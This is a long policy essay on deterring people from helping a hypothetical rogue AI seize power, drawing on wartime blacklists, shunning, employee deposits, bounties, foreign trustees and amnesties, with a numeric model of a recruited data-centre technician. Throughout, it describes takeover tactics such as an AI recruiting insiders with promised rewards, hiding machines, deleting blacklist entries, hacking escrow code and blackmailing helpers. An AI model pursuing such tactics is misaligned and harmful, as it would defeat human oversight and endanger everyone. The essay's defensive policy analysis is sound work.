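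To get off the list, a firm had to satisfy the same six agencies, usually by ending whatever had put it there. If each agency independently approved nine out of ten deserving requests, all six would approve only about half of them. In the First World War, officials had recommended another way off the list for firms in Brazil, Cuba and Panama. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the War Trade Board*, a name could come off if the local government asked for this, took responsibility for the firm's future conduct and gave sufficient guarantees.

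The 1941 list grew quickly. *300 Firms Put on Blacklist* (The Pittsburgh Press, 1941) reports that on 26 September the government added 300 names and removed 65, some because the firms had taken corrective action. The first edition, the State Department's *The Proclaimed List of Certain Blocked Nationals* (1941), had 56 pages, and the revised edition of February 1942, when the country was at war, had 163.

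### What the list achieved

In July 1941, German troops had been advancing into the Soviet Union for nearly a month. A merchant in Buenos Aires could reasonably think Germany would win, so a threat to punish him after the war would have meant little. Losing his American suppliers hurt his business immediately, and Germany could do little to replace them because the British navy had cut off most of its trade with South America.

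The State Department told Argentina that the great majority of firms it had removed from the list had voluntarily corrected their conduct. This suggests that the list changed behaviour, but the department ran the list itself, and its claim doesn't show how many listed firms changed nothing.

Officials also used the list to shame people. In *The Secretary of State to Diplomatic Representatives in the American Republics* (1942), Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, asked embassies to suggest Axis-inspired schools, chambers of commerce and political groups for listing, even though such groups did no trade. He expected the stigma to make opportunists resign first, meaning members who had joined for business or social reasons and were not strongly pro-Axis. He wrote that a few earlier listings of this kind had succeeded.

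The American blacklist bound only people under American jurisdiction. Fox, in *The Deportation of Latin American Germans, 1941-47*, reports that some republics ignored it or only partly complied, and that the American ambassador in Brazil complained it had caused him "no end of trouble". In October 1942 the United States listed *Clarinada*, a pro-Axis magazine in Buenos Aires that carried advertisements from Argentine public banks, and several of those banks were still advertising in it that December. A blacklisted enterprise can survive if someone outside the blacklisting country's jurisdiction keeps paying it.

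Local governments also considered how the war was going. Guatemala's dictator, Jorge Ubico, acted against German farms and companies under American pressure, but only from 1943, after Germany's expansion had stalled and a German victory had become less likely. The loss of American trade had hurt firms while Germany was still strong, but by the time Ubico added his own penalties, threats of punishment after the war were also more frightening.

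### Listing the wrong people

The State Department admitted to Argentina that the list contained "inevitable mistakes". It isn't clear how many there were, but some of officials' information about Germans in Latin America was very poor. According to Fox, the department sent its embassies a paper in February 1941 claiming that virtually all German citizens in the region sincerely supported the Nazis. It asked them for information about individuals and businesses that might confirm this, and much of what they sent back was "wholly incorrect".

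Fox describes the removal of nearly 4,000 Germans from Latin America to American internment camps. In 1945 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, reluctantly admitted that some of them were innocent. Friedman (2003), in *Nazis and Good Neighbors*, finds that most of the deportees posed no danger and that some were Jewish refugees. Deporting a person is a different decision from blacklisting a firm, but officials probably used some of the same reports for both.

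Officials could also have commercial motives. The State Department insisted that it never used the list to win trade. Fox argues that the department used the deportations to replace German business with American business. Fox quotes an American vice consul in Peru who wanted to deport Germans in 1944, whether or not they were spies, because they threatened American prospects in future markets. Officials who wanted to help a firm would be tempted to accept weak evidence for listing its rivals.

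### A modern sanctions list

The closest American equivalent today is the list of well over ten thousand names kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). To add a person, OFAC needs reason to believe that they meet the conditions in a presidential order. It can rely on secret evidence, and it normally gives no warning, because the person could use the time to move money. Americans must then freeze any of the person's property they hold and stop doing business with them. A listed person can ask OFAC to reconsider or go to court, but judges usually defer to OFAC.

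Many foreign firms obey too, because they need American banks or software. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. He told *Le Monde* that he had lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. He kept his job because the court supported him.

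A powerful employer can help someone withstand being blacklisted. The United States put Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's chief executive, on its sanctions list in August 2020. That November, she told a television interviewer that she had no bank account and that the government was paying her in cash, which she kept in piles at home. She stayed in office until 2022.

An ordinary person has no such protection. In 1995 the Treasury listed Muhammad Salah, an American citizen living near Chicago, over his links to the Palestinian group Hamas. He then needed official permission for a job and for everyday purchases. In 2007 a jury acquitted him of a racketeering conspiracy to support Hamas but convicted him of obstructing justice. He stayed on the list until late 2012, when the Treasury removed him about two months after he sued.

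The list can also harm people who were never on it. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on it. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names, and it had put the same kind of alert in its files on at least 8,000 other people.

### Captain Boycott

Neighbours can impose heavy losses without a blacklist. In 1880 Charles Boycott managed land in the west of Ireland for Lord Erne. After poor harvests the tenants asked for lower rents, and in September he tried to evict some of them. Days earlier the Irish politician Charles Stewart Parnell had urged a crowd to shun anyone who took over an evicted tenant's farm, as people had once shunned lepers. Boycott's neighbours treated him the same way. His servants and farm workers left, and shops in the nearby town refused to serve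 him.

A shopkeeper who shunned Boycott lost one customer, while Boycott lost nearly everything he needed to run a farm. Each participant in a shunning therefore gives up little, but each shopkeeper could still be tempted to serve him quietly and leave the shunning to others. Some people discouraged this with threats. Boycott wrote to *The Times* that his blacksmith had received a letter threatening murder if he did any more work for Boycott.

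That November about fifty volunteers from Ulster came to bring in his crops, guarded by roughly a thousand soldiers and police. People at the time estimated that the operation cost at least 10,000 pounds, for crops worth about 500. Boycott left Ireland in December.

Today it would be much easier to support someone whose neighbours had turned against her. Boycott needed local people to dig his potatoes and carry his post, but an AI could find the technician online work and have her shopping delivered by people who had never heard of her. It might also provide some of the company she had lost.

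### Shunning under occupation

Norwegians shunned Germans and members of the collaborating party during the German occupation. Passengers on Oslo's trams stood rather than sit beside them, until the authorities banned standing when a seat was free. Athletes refused to enter competitions run by the new sports authorities, and spectators stayed away.

Shunning can outlast a formal blacklist because a government needs working banks and customs offices to enforce a list, while a tram passenger only needs to recognise the person beside her. The police also can't easily arrest a whole tram of passengers for shunning someone. Shunning probably kept some people from joining the party, but the party still grew until late 1943, perhaps partly because members made new friends inside it.

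Resistance groups published the names of collaborators so that people could shun them. Friedrich reports that in May 1943 the Polish underground published a list of 38 policemen it had condemned for their conduct. The Polish police under German command then had about 16,000 men, so about one in 420 was on the list. If an ordinary policeman thought being named would be as bad as life in prison, worth 200 on the technician's scale, and put his own chance of being named at one in 420, his expected loss would be less than 0.5. The list would have worried notorious policemen much more.

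Underground groups also named people on thin evidence. In August 1942 the American magazine *Life* printed a list of French people whom the resistance had condemned for collaborating, including the singer Maurice Chevalier. He had sung in Germany at a camp for French prisoners of war, where he had been held in the First World War. In return, the Germans had released ten prisoners. After the liberation a French committee cleared him and he went back to performing.

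The Polish writer Stanisław Wasylewski worked with *Gazeta Lwowska*, a Polish-language newspaper that German propaganda officials ran from 1941 to 1944. A court acquitted him after the war, but Friedrich writes that his left-wing colleagues still treated him as an outcast, and he could not go back to writing. Because an acquittal may not end this kind of penalty, a potential collaborator who is counting on a good lawyer has reason to fear it, and so does someone who is innocent.

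People whose side had come to power shut Wasylewski out after Germany had lost. Friedrich describes how Poland's new communist rulers tried to discredit their political opponents by equating them with Nazi collaborators, while rehabilitating former members of the wartime police whom they wanted to win over. So the shame depended partly on who had won, as the charge of treason did in England after 1485.

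### When people expect the other side to win

According to Friedrich, Poles sharply distinguished cooperation from treachery only late in the war, when they could see that Germany was losing. Conduct that had passed as making the best of things in 1940 looked like betrayal by 1944, though German brutality had also grown.

If the AI were gaining ground, people would become less willing to shun a technician who had helped it. A colleague who refuses to speak to her loses very little now, but if the AI wins, he may need a favour from her or fear her resentment. The more likely the AI looks to win, the more reason he has to stay on good terms with her.

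Suppose shunning would be as bad as 40 for her if everyone joined in. If everyone kept it up whatever the AI's odds, it would deter her even if she were certain the AI would win, because 40 is more than the 20 she would gain by helping. Now suppose the share of people shunning her is 1 − q, so that half shun her when the AI's chance of winning is 0.5 and a tenth do when it is 0.9. Her loss from shunning is then 40(1 − q), and she helps once q is above 140/160, or about 0.88. Like a longer prison sentence, shunning that fades this way raises her threshold from 0.83 but doesn't deter her at every q.

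A formal blacklist has a similar weakness. Banks comply with sanctions mainly because they fear government fines, and they would fear the fines less if they doubted that the government would survive. Automatic systems might keep a blacklist working for longer, since a payment network can decline a card without anyone deciding to do so that day. But an AI that had broken into the network could delete names from the blacklist.

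Publishing names can also make the AI look stronger. A public list of its helpers would prove to the technician that others have joined, which the AI can't easily do itself. If officials named 20 unknown helpers in the workforce of 100, the others might raise their estimate of the AI's odds from 0.40 to 0.50, which was enough to get everyone to help. Officials could prevent this by showing that the 20 had already lost their access, so their help no longer counted.

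### A blacklist for an AI's helpers

A blacklist for people who helped a rogue AI could exclude them from several things.

| Excluded from | What the technician would lose | How she or the AI could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories and data centres | Her career, and the access that makes her useful to the AI | The AI recruits a colleague who isn't on the list |
| Computing services | The ability to rent servers for the AI | A front company or a friend opens the account |
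| Payment systems | Her bank account and cards | Cash, cryptocurrency or a relative's account |
| Professional bodies | Standing among colleagues | She may not belong to one |

Barring her from laboratories and data centres would help even if it didn't deter her, because she could no longer reach the machines. It would also cost her the most, since few other employers would pay for her skills.

Excluding her from payment systems would also make the AI's money worth less to her. If she expected to lose 25 from being listed and the AI could make up 10 of that, her net loss would be 15, and she would help once q was above 0.96. To make up more, the AI would need ways for her to spend what it sent her. Lam's government could hand her cash, but a hidden AI would need someone to deliver it, and that person would be another helper for investigators to find.

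Expulsion from a professional body would matter least, because computing has no general equivalent of a doctor's licence. FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers under government supervision, is a better model. It can bar a person from working for any of its member firms. The person gets a hearing and can appeal to a federal agency, and anyone can look up the result. AI companies and data-centre operators could set up a similar system, but the ban would have to cover contractors too, or a barred technician could return as a cleaner or an electrician.

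None of this affects a helper nobody has discovered. The Latin American firms traded openly under their own names, so officials could find many of them in shipping and bank records. The technician's hidden row of machines leaves far fewer traces. The Proclaimed List's rule against cloaks would also be harder to enforce against an AI that could set up a new front company whenever it lost one.

### Who could run it

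Companies could start a blacklist quickly because they know their own staff. But an agreement among competitors not to hire certain people can break competition law. In 2010 the US Justice Department made six technology companies, including Google and Apple, give up agreements not to approach one another's employees.

Secret company lists have a worse record. In 2009 the British data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept files on 3,213 construction workers for more than 40 building firms. Some workers were listed because they had raised safety concerns. Those the firms turned down often didn't know why, so they couldn't correct their files. AI companies would also be tempted to list employees who embarrassed them, and those employees might be the most willing to report a colleague for helping an AI take power.

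A government that ran the blacklist could give people better rights and make banks and computing services comply. In the United States, the emergency law behind most listings by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so Congress might have to pass a new law to cover an American AI. The list would also have to name people and companies rather than the AI. In 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC could not block the parts of the service that were self-running code nobody could own or control, and in 2025 the Treasury removed the listing.

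A list kept by only one country would leave a gap like the one American authorities found in Argentina, since the technician could take her skills to a laboratory abroad. Governments with advanced AI industries would need to recognise one another's listings and to guard against rivals using the list to keep talented people out of each other's companies.

Whoever ran the blacklist would need good evidence, because real helpers would be rare. Suppose 100,000 people have access to important machines and 20 of them are helping an AI. A screening method that catches 18 of the helpers and wrongly flags one honest person in a thousand would flag about 100 innocent people, so roughly 85 percent of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. Investigators could use such a method to decide whom to look at, but banning people on that basis alone would be reckless.

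Wrongful listing also weakens deterrence, which depends on how much helping adds to the technician's chance of being listed. If she has a 25 percent chance of being listed when she helps and none when she refuses, and listing is as bad as 100, then C is 25. If a careless list also gave honest people a 6 percent chance, C would fall to 19, and she would help if she were nearly certain the AI would win. Anyone the authorities had already listed by mistake would have little more to lose by helping.

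A list with two stages might balance speed against accuracy. On reasonable suspicion, an official could suspend someone's access to sensitive machines for two weeks, while her employer kept paying her and nobody published her name. A longer ban from jobs, computing services or payments would need a hearing where she could see and answer the evidence. The short suspension would stop most of the help at once, and a mistaken one would do limited harm. But the suspension would add little to C, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the longer ban, and the authorities could hold the hearing for it only while their institutions still worked.

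## Deposits, forfeitable pay and outside enforcers

Officials blacklist someone after she has misbehaved, so their institutions must still be working then. An employer can instead hold some of a worker's money before an AI has approached anyone, and return it if she behaves well.

### How large a deposit must be

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, suggested such an arrangement for police officers and others who might take bribes. Recruits would pay an entrance fee, earn somewhat more than the usual wage, and receive a pension at the end of their service. Officers dismissed for misconduct would lose the pension. Economists at the New York Federal Reserve proposed something similar for bankers in Liberty Street Economics' *Performance Bonds for Bankers*, and compared it to the deposit on a rented flat. The landlord has less need to inspect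 the flat because the tenant wants the money back.

Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) show in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* that the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from misconduct divided by the chance of being caught. The technician can expect at most 20 from the AI's promise, when she is certain that it will win. If her employer has a one-in-four chance of discovering her before the contest ends, the deposit must exceed 20/0.25, or 80, to deter her at every q. Losing that deposit would be two-fifths as bad for her as life in prison.

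| Chance of discovery before the outcome | Deposit needed against a promise worth 20 | Deposit needed if the AI also pays her 10 in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 600 |

She probably has other things to lose if she is discovered. If losing her job would be as bad for her as losing 50, a deposit slightly above 30 would be enough.

When she would get the money back matters as much as the amount. Suppose her employer keeps the deposit for ten years and she expects an AI victory to wipe it out. Forfeiting it then matters to her only if humans win, and a deposit of 80 raises her threshold only from 0.83 to 0.86. The deposit can deter her at every q only if honest staff get it back in time to spend it before the contest ends.

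### Why employers rarely ask for one

By this arithmetic, an employer could demand enormous deposits and barely monitor its staff. Dickens and colleagues point out that real employers monitor heavily and rarely demand explicit deposits. In 1983 about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and a later survey found that businesses spent about 12 billion dollars a year on security.

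Many workers don't have the cash for a deposit, though that doesn't explain why firms don't take whatever cash workers do have. A more serious problem is that an employer holding a large deposit gains by falsely accusing an honest worker. Giving forfeited money to charity doesn't remove the problem, because an employer could still threaten to send a worker's deposit to the Red Cross unless she accepted lower pay. Dickens and colleagues ask whether their readers would trust them with 10,000 dollars that they could only give away.

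American and English courts are another obstacle, since they won't enforce a contract penalty much larger than the harm done. Helping an AI take power could do enormous harm, but a company might struggle to prove how much one hidden row of machines had done. California, where many AI companies are based, also forbids employers to take a cash bond from a worker unless they entrust the worker with property of equivalent value.

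Dickens and colleagues suspect the most important obstacle is a sense of unfairness. Managers hesitate to impose punishments that seem disproportionate, and honest staff who feel suspected may work less well. At a data centre, resentment could also make staff less willing to report a strange message or an unfamiliar machine.

### Hostages

Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) uses the word "hostage" for anything valuable that one side of a bargain puts at risk to make its promise believable. Suppose a supplier must spend 10 on equipment that is useful for only one customer, and then 40 on making the goods. If the customer could cancel freely, the supplier might lose that 10. So the customer hands over something worth 10, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels, and the supplier charges 50. The customer then takes the goods whenever they are worth more than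 40 to it, because cancelling would lose it 10, and those are the cases in which the goods are worth making.

A hostage deters more strongly if the person who gives it values it highly, but the holder is more tempted to keep it on a false pretext if he values it too. Williamson imagines a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage to show good faith. He should send the ugly one, because the other side has less reason to look for an excuse to keep her. Similarly, the technician would be safer putting at risk something that her employer can't use, such as a licence to work in data centres. Her employer could still threaten to have the licence withdrawn, so an independent panel should decide whether she loses it.

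In the simple model in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009), a hostage makes a promise reliable if the person who hands it over values it more than the gain from cheating. The model assumes that cheating always comes to light. The technician's cheating might not, so the deposit has to be four times as large. Raub adds that a hostage can also work as a signal, since someone who plans to cheat is less willing to hand one over. But a technician who is sure that the AI will soon win and make money useless would hand over any sum, so the signal is least reliable for the people who most need watching.

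In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman tells a story about misjudging a hostage's value. In 1152 King Stephen of England was besieging a castle held by John Marshal, who gave his young son William as a hostage during a truce and then used the truce to resupply the castle. When Stephen threatened to hang the boy, Marshal replied that he had the hammer and anvils to make better sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it. A company that judged a deposit by its cash value could similarly overestimate its worth to someone who expected money to become worthless. However, the company's threat is easier to believe than Stephen's, because keeping a deposit is less cruel than hanging a child.

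### Shares and deferred pay at AI companies

Many AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees typically earn over about four years. Someone who is dismissed loses the shares she hasn't yet earned, so those shares already work something like a deposit. They are also legally safer for the company than an explicit deposit. Dickens and colleagues note that courts don't usually treat dismissal as a penalty, even if the worker loses seniority pay worth more than the harm she did.

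But shares are a claim on a company's future profits, which someone who expects an AI to win would not expect to collect. Shares worth 80 would therefore raise the threshold for helping only to 0.86, as the ten-year deposit does, and even shares worth 800 would raise it only to 0.94. If investors also fear a takeover and sell, staff will have less to lose just as the AI's offer becomes more attractive.

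Returning withheld pay to staff every few months would avoid much of this problem, but the sums would be small. Three months of partly withheld salary might be worth 5 to the technician, so a one-in-four chance of discovery would make her expected loss only 1.25. Withheld pay could add to the fear of losing her job, but it couldn't deter her on its own. A larger amount, withheld over several years, would be returned too late if she expected a takeover soon.

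Some of the people who could help an AI may also have no shares to forfeit. A senior engineer may own shares worth millions of dollars, while the technician, who works for the company that runs the building, may own none. A security guard or cleaner almost certainly owns none. An AI that needed someone to open a door would do well to approach the people with the least to forfeit.

An employer can also misuse forfeitable pay. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff in exit documents that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from the agreements. Employees who could lose their savings for speaking out would be less likely to warn anyone that a system was out of control. A rule for AI companies should therefore list the acts that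 lead to forfeiture, such as lending credentials or hiding machines, and explicitly protect speech.

Some proposals would penalise silence instead. ProMarket's *How Financial Contracting Could Help Police Force to Manage Its Aim More* (2023) suggests holding back part of police officers' pay each year, which they might lose if they failed to intervene or speak up about a colleague. In a data centre, a similar rule would penalise someone who noticed a hidden row of machines and said nothing. But it is hard to prove what someone noticed, and staff who feared losing pay might report every unlabelled server.

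### Paying people who report an offer

A bounty for reporting an AI's approach can be much smaller than a deposit and still deter the technician. If she helped the AI, she would certainly give up the bounty, but she would probably keep the deposit, since she has only a one-in-four chance of being discovered. So a bounty above 20 is enough if she gets it at once and would value it whoever won, whereas a deposit would have to be above 80.

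A medal and a pension awarded after a human victory would depend on who wins, as a prison sentence would. If she valued them at 20, they would raise her threshold only to 0.86.

Money paid today may lose its appeal if she thinks an AI victory would make it useless before she could spend it. A reward she can enjoy immediately would be safer, such as a year of paid leave starting next week or help moving her family to another city.

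She may also fear the AI more if she reports it than if she quietly refuses. If she thinks a victorious AI would do her an extra harm of 10 for reporting it, the bounty must exceed 30 to deter her from helping whatever the value of q. Keeping her name secret would reduce this fear, though an AI that had approached only three people could guess who reported it.

Bounties encourage false reports. Landes and Posner's *The Private Enforcement of Law* discusses a proposal by Becker and Stigler to hand law enforcement to private firms, and bounties are a much older form of the same idea. From the 1690s the English government paid 40 pounds for the conviction of a highway robber. A gang led by Stephen McDaniel collected the money by luring young men into robberies or falsely accusing them, and at least one innocent man was hanged before investigators exposed the gang in 1754.

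A technician could forge a message from an AI far more easily than McDaniel could stage a robbery, so investigators should pay only for offers they can trace to a real system. But if a technician with a real offer expected them to trace it only half the time, the bounty would have to exceed 40. Investigators would also have to pay quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects in large cases, often years after the tip. During a takeover attempt, a reward that slow might be worth no more than the medal.

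### Lending money to one side

Governments have sometimes given large groups of people a financial interest in keeping them in power. William III took the English throne from James II in 1689, and in 1694 the new Bank of England lent William's government money for its war with France, which supported James. Lenders feared that if James or his heir regained the throne, he would refuse to repay loans raised to keep his family out. In 1711 *The Spectator*, a London periodical, printed an allegory in which James's heir held a sword in one hand and, in the other, a sponge to wipe out the debt.

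Jonathan Swift, who opposed the government's wars, claimed the same year that William's advisers had borrowed for this purpose. Lenders, he wrote, had a strong interest in preserving "that Government, which they trusted with their Money". Wells and Wills (2000), in *Revolution, Restoration, and Debt Repudiation*, find evidence that threats to the new institutions, including the threat of a Stuart return, caused turmoil in London's financial markets. This is consistent with the idea that lenders feared losing their money. It doesn't show that they did anything to help the king, and surviving records contain too little about their motives to settle the question.

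Owning government bonds gives someone a reason to want her government to win, but almost no reason to refuse to help an AI. Suppose the technician owns bonds worth 100 to her that would become worthless if the AI won. In the workforce of 100 people, each helper raised the AI's odds by half a percentage point, so helping lowers the bonds' expected value by only 0.5. If she refuses, she still loses the bonds if the AI wins, and she can sell them as its odds rise.

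In 1745 James's grandson, Charles Edward Stuart, landed in Scotland and marched as far south as Derby. London's financiers had strong reasons to want him defeated, yet many rushed to exchange their Bank of England notes for coin, which made the Bank more likely to fail. Merchants responded by publishing a list of those who promised to keep accepting the notes. A merchant on the list who refused a note would have publicly broken his word, so each of them had something to lose by refusing.

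Foreign lenders were no more dependable. In 1772 the writer Thomas Mortimer argued that foreigners who owned British debt were unlikely to conspire against Britain, because a revolution there would cost them money. The Dutch were Britain's most important foreign creditors, but they tried to stay neutral when the American colonies rebelled, and by the end of 1780 Britain and the Dutch Republic were at war.

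Governments sold war bonds to far more people in the twentieth century. Germans had lent their government nearly 100 billion marks by the autumn of 1918, but sailors still mutinied and soldiers still went home. In the Second World War some 85 million Americans bought war bonds, and anyone who lost confidence could cash the most common kind after 60 days.

Bonds could still help in other ways. Millions of bondholders might vote for spending on defences against AI, or be more willing to report a neighbour who was helping a rogue AI. A government could also make owners forfeit their bonds if they helped one, which would turn the bonds into deposits. But a government bond would be a poor deposit because it would probably become worthless if the AI won.

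### Enforcers beyond the AI's reach

An AI's victory might be local (one company or country), partial (much of the world, with some independent states surviving) or total. Someone who expects a local victory still has reason to fear courts and creditors elsewhere.

Suppose the technician thinks there is a 10 percent chance that humans keep control of her country, a 50 percent chance that the AI takes her country but other states survive, and a 40 percent chance that it takes everything. If the AI would reward her in both of the last two cases, its promise is worth 18, while punishment at home still counts for only 10, as before. But foreign courts could also punish her if the AI took only her country, and an 8 percent chance of conviction there would make up the difference. If she thought there was only a 5 percent chance of that outcome and an 85 percent chance of total AI victory, foreign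 courts would need an 80 percent chance of convicting her.

Courts abroad sometimes punish people whose own side still holds power. In January 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes against humanity, while Bashar al-Assad still ruled Syria. The court could try him only because he had moved to Germany, and officers who stayed in Damascus were out of its reach. A collaborator could likewise avoid trial by staying under the AI's protection, but would lose the freedom to travel.

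Outsiders can control money held abroad more easily than they can control people. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves were in the United States, which froze them. A data-centre operator could place staff deposits with trustees in several countries. If an AI took over the operator's country, the trustees could still pay honest staff who escaped and refuse to pay those who had helped the AI.

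But outsiders have their own interests. In February 2022, while Afghans were going hungry, President Biden set aside half of the frozen Afghan reserves for possible claims by families of people killed in the attacks of September 2001. Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025. A state might likewise prefer trading with an AI that ruled its neighbour to prosecuting the AI's helpers, especially if it feared the AI would take it over next.

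An automatic mechanism, such as a program on a public cryptocurrency network, would not depend on anyone's resolve. The program could hold each deposit and release it every month unless a panel had voted to withhold it. It could carry out the panel's decision but couldn't identify by itself who had helped the AI. If the panel disappeared, the program would have to pay everyone or nobody, and neither would deter the technician.

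Programs of this kind can also fail. In June 2016 a hacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by code on the Ethereum network, and took about $50 million in cryptocurrency. A month later most of the network's users agreed to rewrite the record and return the money. An AI skilled at hacking might find a similar flaw, and if it controlled enough of the network's computers, it could rewrite the record itself.

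People with instructions written in advance may be harder to subvert. Each British nuclear-armed submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling its commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Trustees abroad could hold similar instructions for staff deposits, including what evidence to accept if the employer stopped answering. They would have to decide whether a message from the employer came from people or from an AI.

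| What the technician could lose | After a local AI victory | After a partial one | After a total one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit held by her employer | Gone if the AI controls the employer or the country | Probably gone | Gone |
| Deposit held by trustees abroad | Trustees can still withhold it | Depends on whether their country survives and cooperates | Gone |
| Freedom to travel without arrest | Foreign courts can still try her | Only in states willing to defy the AI | No court is left |
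| Deposit held by a program | Earlier decisions still take effect | The same, while the network is secure | Only if the AI allows it |
| Bounty she has already enjoyed | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |

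## When harsh threats keep collaborators on the AI's side

The threat of prison after a human victory can stop the technician from helping the AI. If she helps anyway, the same threat gives her a reason to want the AI to win.

Before she hid the machines, she gained nothing from a rise in the AI's odds, since the running example leaves out any harm to holdouts. Afterwards, each extra percentage point is worth 1.2 to her, with 0.2 coming from the better chance of a reward and 1 from the smaller chance of punishment. Most of her motive for helping the AI further now comes from the threat of punishment by human courts. If she already faces life in prison, hiding a second row of machines may not make her sentence worse.

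### When returning pays

Suppose that after two months she thinks about confessing. Let L be the penalty for someone who confesses and returns, measured on the same scale as S. Most of a long sentence would fall after the contest, so assume that she suffers L only if humans win. If she stays with the AI, she expects qkR − (1 − q)dS. If she returns, she gives up the reward and expects −(1 − q)L. Returning therefore pays when

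(1 − q)(dS − L) > qkR

With a full pardon, L is zero and she returns whenever she puts the AI's odds below 0.83. This equals her switching threshold, because a full pardon puts her back where she was before she helped. She would take the pardon if the AI's odds had fallen since then, or if she had come to doubt that the AI would pay her. If L is 80, she returns only when she puts the odds below 0.5. If confessing brings the full penalty of 200, she doesn't return at any odds.

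Even halving the sentence if she confesses wouldn't bring her back. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of being convicted and facing a penalty of 200. Confessing would supply the evidence against her and make a penalty of 100 certain, which is no better for her, and she would also lose the AI's reward.

A harsh threat traps her only if it also applies to people who confess. If S were 400 and L stayed at 80, she would return at any odds below 0.86. Better detection also helps. If her chance of conviction were 90 percent instead of 50, she would return at any odds below 0.83 with a penalty of 80 for confessing.

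A collaborator may have more to fear from the AI if she deserts it. If she thinks a victorious AI would do her a harm of 100 for deserting, even a full pardon will bring her back only if she puts the AI's chance of winning below 0.45. A full pardon does protect her from blackmail, because she can safely confess anything the AI threatens to reveal.

### Leaders who fight on

Rulers who have committed atrocities face a similar choice between giving up and holding on. Many used to go abroad. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, mentions Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who retired to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda, who settled in Saudi Arabia. In 1998 British police arrested Chile's former ruler Augusto Pinochet, the first time any country had arrested a foreign former leader for international human rights crimes. Governments also agreed that year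 to create the International Criminal Court (ICC).

Krcmaric compared leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with leaders who had not. Before 1998 the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, leaders who had presided over atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile than the others. A general decline in exile can't explain this gap, because both groups lived through the same years. But few leaders go into exile in any year, so the estimate rests on a small number of cases.

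Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), adds that since 1998 civil wars have lasted significantly longer when such a leader was in power, which was not true earlier. It also finds that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. That comparison is weaker evidence, since much else changed between the two periods, but it is what the technician's rule predicts, because the same threat that deters people who haven't yet done wrong makes those who have more determined to hold out.

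The political scientist Alyssa Prorok studied wars between governments and rebels in 48 countries during the ICC's first eleven years. Her 2025 summary in Just Security, *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, reports no evidence that the court's investigations and warrants helped end wars, and finds that they sometimes prolonged them. For example, the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony stayed away from the signing of a peace agreement in April 2008 because he feared arrest.

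Prorok finds this effect only where leaders don't expect punishment at home. Someone who fears being killed by his own countrymen has little reason to fear a foreign court with no death penalty, and may even prefer it. In 2013 Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel leader whose movement had split violently, walked into the American embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to the ICC. A helper who feared the AI might similarly choose prison, if the authorities could protect her there.

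An amnesty is useful only if the people it covers expect everyone with power over them to respect it. In May 2006 Uganda's president offered amnesty to Kony's group, and an ICC spokesperson replied that Uganda still had to help arrest the suspects. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria, but Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

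The technician would have similar doubts. A federal prosecutor's promise might not stop a state prosecutor or a foreign court from charging her. If she thinks a full pardon has a 50% chance of holding, and expects life in prison if it doesn't, confessing carries an expected penalty of 100, so she stays with the AI. If she thinks the chance is 75%, she returns at odds below 0.71.

### A pardon that everyone foresees

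A pardon that brings helpers back also makes helping less risky for people who haven't started. If the technician knew she could confess without penalty as soon as the AI began to lose, she would never expect punishment, and any reward would be enough to recruit her. But the contest might turn suddenly, or investigators might find her first. Suppose she thinks that, if humans are going to win, she has a 50% chance of realizing it in time to confess. Her expected punishment after a human victory is then halfway between L and the 100 she faces without any offer.

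| Penalty for confessing (L) | She returns if the AI's odds are below | She helps in the first place if its odds are above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 100 or more | She never returns | 0.83 |

In this example a penalty of 40 looks like a reasonable compromise. It restores more than half of the deterrence that a full pardon would lose, and she still returns at fairly high odds. But the figures depend on her chance of confessing in time, which a government can reduce by limiting when and to whom it offers the pardon.

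The middle column also assumes that she must decide at once. Suppose the AI has a 0.75 chance of winning and a full pardon stays open indefinitely. She does better on average by hiding the machines a while longer, because she may collect the reward and may still be able to confess if things go badly. If the offer closes tonight, staying is worth −10 to her and returning is worth 0, so she returns.

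An amnesty deadline works only if people believe it. Uganda opened an amnesty for rebels in 2000 for an initial six months, then kept renewing it for more than a decade. More than 20,000 people used it, but they had little reason to hurry. If each person instead had perhaps 30 days from when they learned what they were helping, there would be no single closing date for politicians to postpone. This would also suit people who find out late, such as a landlord who discovers halfway through a lease that his tenant is a rogue AI. But investigators would have to work out when each person found out, which could be difficult.

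### Pardoning only the first to confess

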